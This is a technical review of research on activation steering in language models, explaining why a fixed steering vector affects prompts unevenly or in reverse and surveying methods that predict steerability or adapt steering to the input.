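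The share of anti-steerable questions is a crude measure because it counts a slope of −0.01 the same as a slope of −3. The mean absolute slope would show whether a vector with many anti-steerable questions has very little effect or has large effects in both directions.

The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models. The rank correlation between the two models' steerabilities across datasets was 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation for the variance of the slopes within a dataset was only 0.47, so this variance depends more on the model than steerability does.

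### Answer letters and Yes/No wording

Tan and colleagues found two features of a question that predicted its slope but had nothing to do with the behaviour. One is whether the trait answer is A or B, and the other, in the persona datasets, is whether it is Yes or No. They call this *steerability bias*. Most datasets were easier to steer towards Yes, but neither letter was generally easier to steer towards. Steering towards B was easier in the dataset about neutral goals, for instance, and steering towards A was easier in one about the model's awareness of being a language model.

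In the terms of sensitivity analysis, the variance of the slopes is the interaction between the vector and the prompt, and these two features each account for part of it:

slope = average slope + effect of letter + effect of wording + remainder.

Suppose the average slope is 1, the letter adds or subtracts 0.5, Yes or No adds or subtracts 1, and the remainder follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If all four combinations of letter and Yes or No are equally common, the variance of the slopes is 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25. The letter accounts for 11% of this variance, and Yes or No and the remainder account for 44% each.

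| Trait answer | Average slope | Share anti-steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, favoured letter | 2.5 | 1% |
| Yes, other letter | 1.5 | 7% |
| No, favoured letter | 0.5 | 31% |
| No, other letter | −0.5 | 69% |

Overall, 27% of these invented questions are anti-steerable. The share is 4% when the trait answer is "Yes" and 50% when it is "No". A researcher who happened to write only questions with "Yes" as the trait answer would measure an average slope of 2 and conclude that the vector was reliable.

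Tan and colleagues plotted how much of the variance in each real dataset the letter explains, and how much more Yes or No explains. In some datasets the two features explain much of the variance, but in many others they leave most of it unexplained. Logit differences have almost no measurement noise, so the rest must come from other properties of the questions, such as their topic or phrasing, or from combinations of the two features that the simple sum leaves out.

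The letter still matters after shuffling, for two reasons. Shuffling ensures that half of the pairs contribute an A-minus-B difference to the vector and half a B-minus-A difference, but these cancel only if they are equally large on average. Even a vector with no trace of the letters can also have a stronger effect on one of them in later layers. Calibration, a common remedy for a model's preference for one letter, doesn't help because it adds a constant to the letter's score, which moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope.

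### What a straight-line fit misses

Each slope summarizes seven measurements in one number, so very different responses can have the same slope. The table below shows four invented questions that all start from a logit difference of zero, with each slope fitted over the same seven strengths.

| Response to strength λ | Effect at 0.5 | Effect at 1 | Effect at 1.5 | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
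| λ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2λ when subtracting, 0 when adding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2λ − λ² | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 1.5λ − λ³ | 0.63 | 0.5 | −1.13 | −0.25 |

The first two questions have the same steerability, but adding the vector has no effect on the second, whose slope comes entirely from the negative strengths. The third has the highest slope in the table, but its effect peaks at strength 1, at half the size the line implies. The fourth counts as anti-steerable, although the vector works as intended at strengths 0.5 and 1.

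Real response curves may be straighter than these. Tan and colleagues recomputed steerability over other ranges of steering strength and found highly consistent trends. This is good evidence about datasets but weaker evidence about single questions, because their curves can bend in different directions and cancel out in the average.

A slope also omits the starting point. With a slope of 1, steering at strength 1.5 changes the model's answer if the unsteered logit difference is −1, but not if it is −6. A vector could therefore have a positive slope on every question in a dataset without changing any answers.

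The largest study of the whole range of steering strengths used free text instead of answer letters. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 everyday prompts and collected 1.42 million answers. The concepts ranged from using emojis to speaking as a caring peer. A language model sorted the answers into those without the concept, those that showed the concept and answered the prompt coherently, and those that no longer made sense. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

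As the strength rose, the first group shrank and the third grew, so the share of successes rose and then fell. When the concept is emojis, a weak vector leaves the answer plain, and a very strong one produces a long row of emojis and little else. This inverted U is a different kind of curvature from any in the table. The vector may still push the model towards the concept at high strengths, but the output is no longer useful.

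Between 11% and 23% of all steered answers were successes, depending on the model and the method of computing the vector. These figures pool every strength tried, including many that were much too weak or too strong. Even so, no single strength worked well for all concepts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took steering from having no effect to producing nonsense, while others had a wide usable range. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were the hardest to steer, with success rates of 7% to 15%, compared with 13% to 30% for the two more abstract groups.

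Fan and colleagues found less variation between prompts than between concepts, which seems to conflict with the large spread within Tan and colleagues' datasets. The format may explain part of the difference, since open-ended prompts have no answer letters to bias the result. The three labels are also much coarser than a logit difference, so two prompts can get the same label even when the effects on them are quite different.

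### Failures at higher strengths

If a steering vector has too little effect on some prompts, one remedy is to choose the strength separately for each prompt. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, Becker, Chu and Lao (2026) drew the strength from a bell curve whose centre and width depend on how similar the steering vector is to a vector for the prompt's concept. They tested the method on two-option questions about traits from the same collection that Tan and colleagues used. At ordinary strengths, steering still had little effect on about a quarter of the prompts. A strength of 8 worked on almost all of these, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic.

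A failure rate of a quarter is probably a best case. The rate was close to that when the experimenters picked the vector that worked best for each of ten datasets, which was often a vector for another behaviour. When they used each dataset's own vector, 40% to 68% of prompts moved the intended way, according to their main table. When they used one fixed strength for every prompt, the range was 35% to 54%.

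The fixed strength was about 3.9, more than twice the largest strength Tan and colleagues used, so some of those failures may have come from steering too strongly, as in the last row of the table of invented responses. The exact percentages may also be unreliable because the paper's tables are inconsistent in places. For one dataset with its own vector, one table gives 77.1% and another gives 52.7%.

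### Concepts that do not steer at all

Some steering vectors have no effect on any input. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, uses the *logit lens* to distinguish the reasons for this. The logit lens takes the activation at a middle layer, applies the calculation that normally turns the final activation into token scores, and checks which token scores highest. If it is the right answer, the concept is already in a form that the model's output stage can decode. Billa also trained a small neural network to correct the activation before that calculation, which can uncover information stored less directly.

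The two measurements give three cases.

- Neither recovers the answer. The concept isn't there yet, and no steering method can work at that layer.
- Only the neural network recovers it. The information is present, but the difference-in-means direction doesn't point at the right output token, and steering with it fails.
- The logit lens recovers it. Steering with the difference in means usually works.

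Gemma-2-2B shows the middle case when it continues sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". The neural network recovered the next item for 91% of prompts at layer 5 of 26, but the logit lens recovered none before layer 18. Steering had no effect at layer 13 but worked at layer 24. Linear probe accuracy would not have revealed where steering fails, since probes classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect.

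Billa compared 24 pairs of contrasting concepts on five models. The best logit-lens accuracy at any layer correlated strongly with the largest rise in the target word's probability (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). Part of this correlation comes from the many concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the models but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on the other three.

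Steering didn't work for two concepts that had reasonable accuracy. For odd and even numbers, the word "odd" ranked only 13,440th among the tokens the direction promoted. For gender, the direction correctly promoted "she", but the word's probability rose by only 0.012. Billa argues that the probability was already about 0.4 and had little room to rise, but this isn't convincing because it could still have risen by about 0.6.

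These cases better explain why an input shows no effect than why it shows the opposite effect. They also describe whole concepts rather than individual inputs, so even a concept in the favourable third case could have many anti-steerable inputs.

### Predicting reliability from the activations

Braun studied 36 of the two-option datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and identified two predictors of which vectors are unreliable. Both require only the activations used to compute the vector, so they can be checked before steering.

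*Directional agreement* is how closely the individual pairs' differences point along the steering vector, measured by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. In the earlier difference-in-means example, the three pairs had differences of (6, 5), (5, 6) and (−2, 1), and the steering vector was (3, 4). Their cosine similarities with the vector are 0.97, 1.00 and −0.18, an average of 0.60.

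*Separation* is the distance between the two groups' average activations along the vector, divided by the typical spread within each group. In the same example, the averages are 5 apart and the spread is about 2.5, so the separation is about 2.

Either measure can be high while the other is low. If every pair had exactly the same difference but the questions were scattered widely along the vector, agreement would be perfect and separation poor. Separation could be excellent and agreement low if every pair differed by the same amount along the vector but also by large, unrelated amounts in other directions.

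Braun found that steering was more reliable on datasets with higher agreement and better separation. An earlier workshop paper by Braun and four co-authors, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), reports the same two relationships. It also reports that the effects of steering varied widely across samples and were often the opposite of what was intended. Braun interprets these results to mean that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well.

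*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* appears to contradict this. The researchers steered open-ended answers towards 100 concepts and recorded, for each prompt, the strength at which a judging model first detected the concept. For each prompt, they also computed the difference vector between an activation that expresses the concept and one that doesn't. If these vectors determined the strength needed, prompts with similar vectors should need similar strengths. On Gemma-2B-IT, the correlation between the similarity of the vectors and the gap in strength was −0.034, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would explain only about 0.1% of the variance.

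Both results can be true, because one concerns whole datasets and the other concerns individual questions. Suppose one dataset has high agreement and an average slope of 3, another has low agreement and an average slope of 0.5, and the slopes within each dataset vary for reasons unrelated to agreement. Agreement then ranks the two datasets correctly but doesn't help identify which questions within a dataset will fail. The cylindrical paper makes a similar distinction, describing steerability as irregular for single samples but measurable in aggregate.

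The experiments also differ in what they compare and which outcome they measure. Braun compares each pair's difference with the steering vector, whereas the cylindrical paper compares two prompts' differences with each other. The strength at which a concept first appears depends partly on how close the unsteered answer already was to it, while a slope doesn't depend on the starting point. A more direct test of whether Braun's measure works for single inputs would compute each held-out question's agreement with the steering vector within one dataset and correlate it with that question's slope.

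Papers disagree about how well separation predicts steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* argues that separation measures only a concept's strength along its main direction and misses sideways components that can help or hinder steering. It cites a 2025 study by Bas and Novak in which separation did not consistently match steering outcomes. Directional agreement is the better predictor on both accounts.

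### Predicting a single outcome after steering starts

The model's first few tokens give more information about whether steering will work. Fan and colleagues let the steered model produce up to six tokens, ran the same tokens through the model without the vector, and compared the activations across several layers. They trained a set of decision trees to predict from this comparison whether the full answer would lack the concept, succeed or stop making sense. With difference-in-means vectors, the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, averaged about 0.80 across the three labels for concepts in the training data and 0.72 for new ones.

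This is consistent with the near-zero correlation in the cylindrical paper, since the predictor uses the model's response to the vector. The predictor's score may also overstate how well it distinguishes between prompts, because the test answers cover many steering strengths, and very weak or very strong steering has a fairly predictable result whatever the prompt. The predictor was indeed most reliable on answers that had stopped making sense. A harder test would use only prompts steered towards the same concept at the same strength.

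### Predicting the strength that a feature needs

Researchers can also steer with directions from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is called a *feature*, and many seem to match recognisable concepts. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tested whether the arrangement of the dictionary predicts how strongly a researcher must add a feature to raise the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points.

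Features with many others pointing in similar directions in the dictionary needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, at −0.55, and was between −0.16 and −0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B. A likely reason is that adding one feature also adds a little of its neighbours. On Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features.

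The relationship can be used to rank features, but it predicts the actual strength too poorly to set one in advance. On Qwen3-8B, it disappeared among features that responded at all, and the features that never reached the threshold tended to be in more crowded regions, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere. Khan and colleagues also averaged each feature's effect over 100 prompts, so a feature that raised refusal by ten points might have done so evenly across prompts or on only a few kinds of request.

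### Models and question formats

The studies cover a narrow range of models, and only some of them can detect a reversed effect.

| Study | Models | Inputs and answers | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-Chat, Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat | A or B, as statements or Yes/No | Single questions and datasets |
| Braun | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Two options, from the same collection | Datasets |
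| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 1B to 9B | A or B with Yes/No | Shares of prompts |
| Billa | Five models from 1.5B to 8B in the main comparison | One-word completions | Concepts |
| *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* | Gemma-2B-IT, with checks on two larger models | Free text of up to 32 tokens | Pairs of prompts |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B | Free text | Single answers |
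| Khan and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B | Free text, scored for refusal | Features |

The evidence that steering's effect often reverses on individual inputs comes almost entirely from testing models of at most 14 billion parameters on one collection of two-option questions. Tan and colleagues say that open-ended text is the setting that ultimately matters, but they used multiple choice because it gives an objective score. They relied on earlier findings that results from the two formats generally agree.

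The free-text studies can't yet fill this gap because their labels don't distinguish a vector that did nothing from one that pushed the model the other way. Fan and colleagues left out every prompt-concept pair where the unsteered answer already showed the concept, so an answer without the concept gets the same label in both cases. Detecting a reversal in free text would require a graded score for the behaviour, or prompts where the unsteered model shows it some of the time.

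## Why a fixed direction can work in one region and fail in another

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so if its effect differs between two prompts, the later layers must be responding differently. Calculus gives an exact condition for their response to be the same everywhere.

### The gradient term and the curvature term

Write m(a) for the logit difference as a function of the activation a at the steered layer and token position. The *gradient* g(a) lists the slope of m along each coordinate. The *Hessian* H(a) is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. For a small strength λ, Taylor expansion gives

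m(a + λv) − m(a) ≈ λ g(a)·v + ½λ² vᵀH(a)v.

The gradient term, λ g(a)·v, scales linearly with the steering strength λ. The curvature term, ½λ² vᵀH(a)v, scales with λ², so it matters more for strong steering. If g(a)·v = 2 and vᵀH(a)v = −2, the effect is 2λ − λ², one of the invented response curves in the previous section.

At very small strengths only the gradient term matters, so the effect can be equal for all activations in a region only if g(a)·v is constant there. If it is, the curvature term is zero, because the slope along v doesn't change as the activation moves along v. The effect is then exactly λ times that constant, as long as steering keeps the activation inside the region.

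This condition is weaker than linearity. For example, if the logit difference is m = 3a₁ + a₂³, it is strongly curved in the second coordinate, but its slope along the first coordinate is 3 on every input.

The condition is also easy to violate. In an earlier example, later layers computed the logit difference by multiplying the activation's two coordinates, so m = a₁a₂. For v = (1, 0), the curvature term is zero and every prompt has a straight-line response, but the slope equals a₂, which was 2 on three of the prompts and −2 on the fourth. A researcher who plots the score against steering strength therefore can't conclude from straight lines alone that the slope is the same for every prompt.

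Between two nearby activations a and a′, the slope along v changes by about (a′ − a)·H(a)v. The effect of v therefore changes when two prompts' activations differ along H(a)v. In the example, H(a)v is (0, 1), so the effect changes with the second coordinate. Such mixed second derivatives also produce interactions between a model's components.

A difference in means is calculated only from two groups of activations, so it does not take into account how later layers use them. The gradient does depend on those layers. It can differ between two prompts with the same activation at the steered position, because later layers also receive information from the other tokens through attention.

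### Normalisation

Most current models rescale the activation before each attention or feed-forward block. The simplest version divides the activation by its length, up to a constant, so the block receives only its direction. A steering vector then acts by turning the activation, and the same vector turns a long activation less than a short one.

Suppose the steering vector has length 5 and is perpendicular to the activation. Adding it turns the activation by an angle whose tangent is 5 divided by the activation's length. An activation of length 10 turns by 26.6 degrees, and one of length 40 turns by 7.1 degrees. After rescaling to length 1, the component along the steering vector is 0.45 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. Turning the longer activation by 26.6 degrees would require a steering vector of length 20.

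When adding a vector turns an activation slightly, only the part of the vector perpendicular to the activation contributes to the turn. If the activation already points along the vector, adding the vector only makes the activation longer, and normalisation removes that change completely.

Normalisation can even reverse the effect. Suppose a later layer computes a score equal to 0.6 times the first coordinate of the rescaled activation plus 0.8 times the second, and the researcher adds (5, 0).

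| Activation | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 0.80 | 0.98 | +0.18 |
| (8, 6) | 0.96 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

The activations (0, 10) and (8, 6) both have length 10, and the score is highest for activations that point along (0.6, 0.8). Steering turns (0, 10) towards that direction and raises its score. Because (8, 6) is already past that direction, the same steering turns it further away and lowers its score. The second input is therefore anti-steerable, even though the readout is linear apart from the rescaling.

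Park, Choe and Veitch derived the uniform effect at the final layer for the activation after the last normalisation. A vector added just before that normalisation is not guaranteed to have a uniform effect.

This matters more when activations vary more in length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) measured this variation in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Lengths were fairly similar in the middle and later layers of the Llama and Qwen models, but varied much more in most layers of Gemma. Other things being equal, a fixed vector should therefore have a less even effect in Gemma.

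In one experiment, probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity did about as well when given only the activation's direction as when given the whole activation. Probes given only its length did little better than chance. Length carries almost no information about these concepts, but it determines how far adding a fixed vector turns the activation.

The length of the activations also affects the quality of the text. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned activations strongly towards a concept, letting them grow modestly reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 and hardly changed the effect on the concept. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Two steering methods can therefore have similar effects on the target behaviour but do different amounts of damage elsewhere.

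### Thresholds and saturation

The same vector can affect a unit that outputs max(0, z) differently depending on where z starts. If the vector raises z by 2, the output stays at 0 when z starts at −5, rises from 0 to 1 when z starts at −1, and rises from 3 to 5 when z starts at 3. The gradient is zero at both −5 and −1, so a measurement with a tiny vector would predict no effect at either point, which is wrong for −1.

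A single threshold can make a vector's effect disappear, but reversing the effect takes at least two. Suppose one unit raises the score for the intended answer, another lowers it, and the vector increases the input to both. The vector then raises the score on prompts that activate only the first unit and lowers it on prompts that activate only the second.

Saturation is the opposite case, in which a quantity is so close to its limit that pushing it further toward the limit barely changes it. For example, an attention head divides its attention between two tokens using a softmax of their scores. If the scores are equal, raising the first token's score by 1 increases its share from 50% to 73%. If the first token is already ahead by 4, the same push increases its share from 98.2% to 99.3%, a change about a twentieth as large.

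A layer has thousands of units, most with smoother thresholds than these, so some of the unevenness may average out. We can't derive how much from calculus alone, so we have to measure how much gradients vary in real models.

### How many directions the output depends on

One way to summarise varying gradients is to multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a matrix, and average the matrices over many inputs:

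C = average of g(a) g(a)ᵀ.

The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions in activation space, and each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of the output along its eigenvector. Engineers call the space spanned by the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues the *active subspace*, because the output barely changes when the input moves perpendicular to it. The output responds to as many perpendicular directions as there are large eigenvalues, and it depends on a single direction if only one eigenvalue is nonzero.

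For a steering vector v, the quantity vᵀCv is the mean squared slope, and the average gradient ḡ gives the mean slope, ḡ·v. Dividing the square of the mean by the mean square gives

(ḡ·v)² / vᵀCv = μ² / (μ² + σ²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the slopes. This is the share of the vector's contribution that is common to all prompts, the same ratio that sensitivity analysis gives for elementary effects. With slopes of 2, 2, 2 and −2, the mean is 1, the mean square is 4 and the share is 0.25.

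C alone doesn't determine this figure because squaring removes the sign, and four slopes of 2 would also have a mean square of 4. The slope can vary even when the output depends on a single direction. If m = (w·a)², every gradient lies along w, but the slope along w has the same sign as w·a.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used this matrix to find steering vectors. They labelled prompts by whether a concept was present and trained a nonlinear predictor of the label from the activations. They computed C from the predictor's gradients, used it to reweight the distances between activations, and trained the predictor again. After several rounds, they took the top eigenvector of C at each layer and added it at every token. As few as 64 labelled prompts were enough. The vectors steered models towards concepts such as Shakespearean English and programming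 languages, and could steer towards several concepts at once.

The gradients are those of the predictor, not the language model. The matrix therefore identifies directions that distinguish prompts with the concept from prompts without it, and these may not be the directions that change the model's output. The method also produces one fixed vector per layer, so the steering does not use anything the nonlinear predictor learned about differences between regions. Because an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) sets it from the correlation with the labels.

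In detecting fabrications, a linear boundary was enough to get most of the accuracy of a nonlinear predictor. On a test for fabricated answers, using the best single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression was right 92.8% of the time and the nonlinear predictor 91.6%. On a more general set of fabrications, linear regression reached 78.6% and the nonlinear predictor 82.0%.

### The case for linearity

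Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) compared slopes across inputs more directly in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. At each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they computed 50 *Jacobians*, matrices that contain the slope of every output coordinate with respect to every input coordinate, and scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. The similarity between Jacobians from unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle layers. For prompts about one concept, such as clouds, the similarity in the middle layers was around 0.5.

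Linearity is weakest in the middle layers, where researchers rely on it most because steering tends to work best there. The similarity score compares the main directions in which a layer's output can change, and by how much, but ignores which input directions cause those changes. A Jacobian and its negative would score 1, although a vector would have opposite effects under the two. Real layers are unlikely to differ this much, since each adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input. Still, a score of 0.8 doesn't establish that one vector has the same effect everywhere. The effect of a steering vector must also pass through all the remaining layers, where small differences between Jacobians can accumulate.

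The practical results are stronger evidence. Skifstad and colleagues computed one set of Jacobians at the average activations, reused it for every prompt, and planned their steering as if the model were linear. This reduced toxic completions from 4.2% to 0.2% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.1% to 0.1% in Llama-3-8B, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by about one point. Their method uses a fixed direction at each layer but sets the strength according to the gap between the current activation and a target.

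Plain activation addition, which adds the same vector for every input, also reduced toxic completions in their comparison, to 1.1% in Gemma and 0.6% in Llama. However, MMLU scores fell by 18 to 19 points in both models. A fixed vector can therefore achieve its goal on average for one kind of text while greatly reducing performance on another.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) report an even stronger result for simple vectors in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*. They froze the original model and trained one vector per layer, the same for every input and token, to imitate a version that reinforcement learning had improved at mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. On most tasks, these vectors recovered over 85% of the improvement. Unlike a difference in means, the vectors were trained to work well through the whole network, but the intervention has the same simple form.

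Cai and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at different tokens. It averaged about 0.019 in the lower and middle layers, so most pairs were nearly at right angles, and it rose to about 0.14 near the output. These are gradients of the training loss, and each token has a different target word, which must account for some of the difference between gradients.

A fixed vector can still work under these conditions because the gradients share a small but consistent component. If the average similarity between pairs of gradients is 0.019, the average similarity between a gradient and the mean direction is the square root of that, about 0.14. Across thousands of tokens, that is enough for a fixed vector to work on average. Having the same effect everywhere would require far more agreement between gradients, so a vector can achieve an 85% recovery and still make some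 answers worse.

The successful direction wasn't unique either. Cai and colleagues trained a series of vectors, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones at every layer, and tested them separately. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered science questions, the first vector gave 67.5% accuracy and the eighth gave 62.0%. So at least eight perpendicular directions can usefully change the output, and finding one that works doesn't show that the model represents the skill only there.

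Linear steering also works better at some layers than others. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) compares 500 difference vectors per layer for each concept, built from 5 pairs of prompts and 100 questions. Strong steering was more common at layers where those vectors pointed the same way, and the best layers varied between concepts. A vector's failure at one layer may therefore mean that the layer is unsuitable for steering, rather than that the concept lacks a linear representation.

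### Curved distances and directions within clusters

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curveball Steering* that activations lie on curved surfaces, so steering in a straight line moves them away from the regions they normally occupy. They tested this in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct.

To measure curvature, Raval and colleagues trained several variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then decode it. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they found the shortest path between the two codes, measuring its length by how far the decoded activation moves. They divided this length by the straight-line distance between the codes. Many of the ratios were well above 1, and they differed between concepts. The researchers concluded that the space isn't flat.

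The ratio can't support that conclusion, because the two lengths are in different units. The path length is a distance between activations, whereas the straight-line distance is between codes. Suppose the decoder multiplies every code by 3. Codes 2 apart then decode to activations 6 apart, so the ratio is 3 even though the space is flat.

A spread of ratios doesn't prove curvature either, because a flat decoder that stretches one coordinate by 3 and leaves another unchanged would give ratios anywhere between 1 and 3, depending on the pair. The learned measure can also lengthen paths where the decoders disagree, whether or not the surface bends there. Decoders tend to disagree where examples are scarce.

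Curvature has a modest effect on the ratio of distance along a surface to straight-line distance when both are in the same units. A quarter of a circle is only 1.11 times as long as the straight line between its ends, and for a half circle the ratio is 1.57. Ratios far above 1 are therefore more likely to come from stretching than from bending, unless the surface is strongly folded.

On artificial data, the ratio rose as Raval and colleagues increased the curvature, so it depends partly on curvature. A fairer ratio would divide the path length by the straight-line distance between the two decoded activations. It would equal 1 for any flat decoder. Running the same procedure on random flat data with the same averages and correlations as the real activations would show how much of the remaining excess above 1 comes from the fitting.

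Their second piece of evidence doesn't depend on the learned distance. They grouped the activations that lacked a behaviour into clusters and computed a separate difference vector for each cluster, using the matching activations that showed the behaviour. For corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, the cluster vectors pointed in very different directions from the overall vector and formed separate groups. The clusters were clearer for the four behaviours than for the four tones of voice, such as humour and sadness.

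Clustering can create some of this disagreement by itself. Suppose the same vector v is right for every prompt, and both members of each pair vary randomly and independently in some unrelated coordinate, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If we split the pairs by whether the first member is above or below 0 in that coordinate, the first members average +0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other, while their partners average 0 in both. The difference vector is then v with 0.8 subtracted in that coordinate for the first group and v with 0.8 added for the second, even though v is right for both.

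The artefact shrinks if the two members of a pair resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.9 in that coordinate, the sideways parts would be only 0.08. Each pair in this study shares a question, which should make the correlation fairly high, so at least some of the disagreement is probably real. Even if it is real, we can't tell from the geometry whether a cluster's own vector steers that cluster better.

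### Circular features

Some concepts have no single correct direction, even in principle, because their features need at least two dimensions. Raval and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found the days of the week arranged in a circle, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found helices in models doing addition.

Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced in order around a circle, and a researcher wants a vector that means "one day later". The step from Monday to Tuesday works for Monday. Added to Friday, it gives a point whose nearest day is Thursday, because steps on the far side of the circle run in roughly the opposite direction. Averaging the steps over all seven days doesn't help, because they form a closed loop and add up to zero. The difference in means between "next day" and "same day" is therefore also zero.

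A fixed vector can, however, move every day of the week on the same circle close to Monday. Adding three times Monday's position brings each day within 20 degrees of Monday, closer than to any other day. Whether a fixed vector works therefore depends on whether the task is to move all inputs to one place or to move each input relative to its starting point. Steering for refusal or a tone of voice looks more like the first kind of task, and changing a date or a number looks more like the second.

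### The cylindrical hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* offers an explanation that keeps concepts linear and needs no curved surface. For each prompt, the researchers draw an axis from the current activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. A steering vector computed from many prompts won't point exactly along any one prompt's axis, so it also has a part perpendicular to that axis. The researchers summarise the perpendicular directions by a plane.

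Some sectors of this plane help bring out the concept, while others strengthen competing concepts that delay or suppress it. The axis alone doesn't determine which sectors help. If there are more concepts than dimensions, many different mixtures of concepts add up to the same axis, and whether a given sideways push helps or hurts can depend on the mixture.

The researchers mapped these sectors around individual prompts by adding vectors with different sideways parts and measuring how unlikely a target sentence was under the model. Moving into some sectors helped and moving into others hurt, and the sectors stayed in place at different distances along the axis. By Taylor expansion, any smooth function should show much the same pattern. If its gradient has a component in the plane, moving with that component raises the output and moving against it lowers the output. The pattern also changed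 from prompt to prompt, which is more informative because it means that the gradient changed too.

Another experiment, on Gemma-2B-IT, removed the sideways part of the vector in small steps. When more of it remained, the concept appeared at lower strengths, but the text also became incoherent sooner. The sideways part clearly has an effect. However, keeping more of it makes the vector longer, and a longer vector would be expected to cause both changes anyway.

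Overlap between linear concepts explains why steering one disturbs another, but not why adding v can have opposite effects on the same concept in different prompts. If a concept's score were a fixed weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, adding v would change it by the same amount on every prompt, whatever other concepts were present. Opposite effects therefore require a nonlinear step, such as normalisation, a threshold or competition between possible next words.

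### Steering that depends on the input

If the right direction differs between regions, a method that adapts to the input should do better than a fixed vector, and several groups have built such methods for this reason. Li, Li and Huang (2026) argue in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* that a single vector has weak or reversed effects where the locally effective direction has changed. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues attribute the weak results of earlier methods to interventions that are fixed, take a single step and ignore position in the text.

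Li and colleagues follow the Taylor argument most closely. They train a smooth function to score how strongly an activation expresses the concept, then steer each activation along its gradient. They report stronger and more reliable control than with fixed vectors. As with Beaglehole and colleagues' predictor, this is the gradient of a learned score, not of the language model's output. A natural comparison would use the function's average gradient as a fixed vector, since both methods would then benefit equally from the training.

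*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no training of this kind. For selected attention heads, the method sorts activations with the concept into two to six clusters and those without it into the same number. It then pairs clusters across the two groups so that the resulting directions agree as closely as possible, and chooses one of these directions for each new activation. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method beat the best fixed approach by 9.9% on average across six models. The score combines truthfulness with informativeness, so a model can't do well by always saying "I don't know".

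The fixed version of Wang and colleagues' method had nine combinations of strength and number of heads to choose from, while the clustered version had 45 because it added five choices for the number of clusters. More combinations give more chances of a lucky result, but the researchers kept half of the questions for the final test, which limits this problem. Overfitting should hurt a clustered method on new questions, because each direction comes from fewer examples and is noisier. A gain on held-out questions is therefore evidence of a real improvement.

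The improvement could also come from gentler steering rather than better-suited directions. One version of the method picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, which, among vectors of equal length, is the one that turns the activation least. A smaller turn would leave more of the original answer intact and could raise the informativeness score even if the direction were no better for that input. Giving each input a random direction from the same set, while matching the angle by which the activation turns, would separate the two explanations.

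Curveball steering moves each input's activations in a different direction and by a different distance. To do this, Raval and colleagues map activations into a 20-dimensional space with a curved coordinate system, take a fixed step there, and map the result back. They compared this method with a difference-in-means vector on four behaviours in multiple-choice questions and four tones of voice in free text. The figures below are changes in the probability of the target answer, in percentage points.

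| Behaviour | Llama, Curveball | Llama, fixed vector | Phi, Curveball | Phi, fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |

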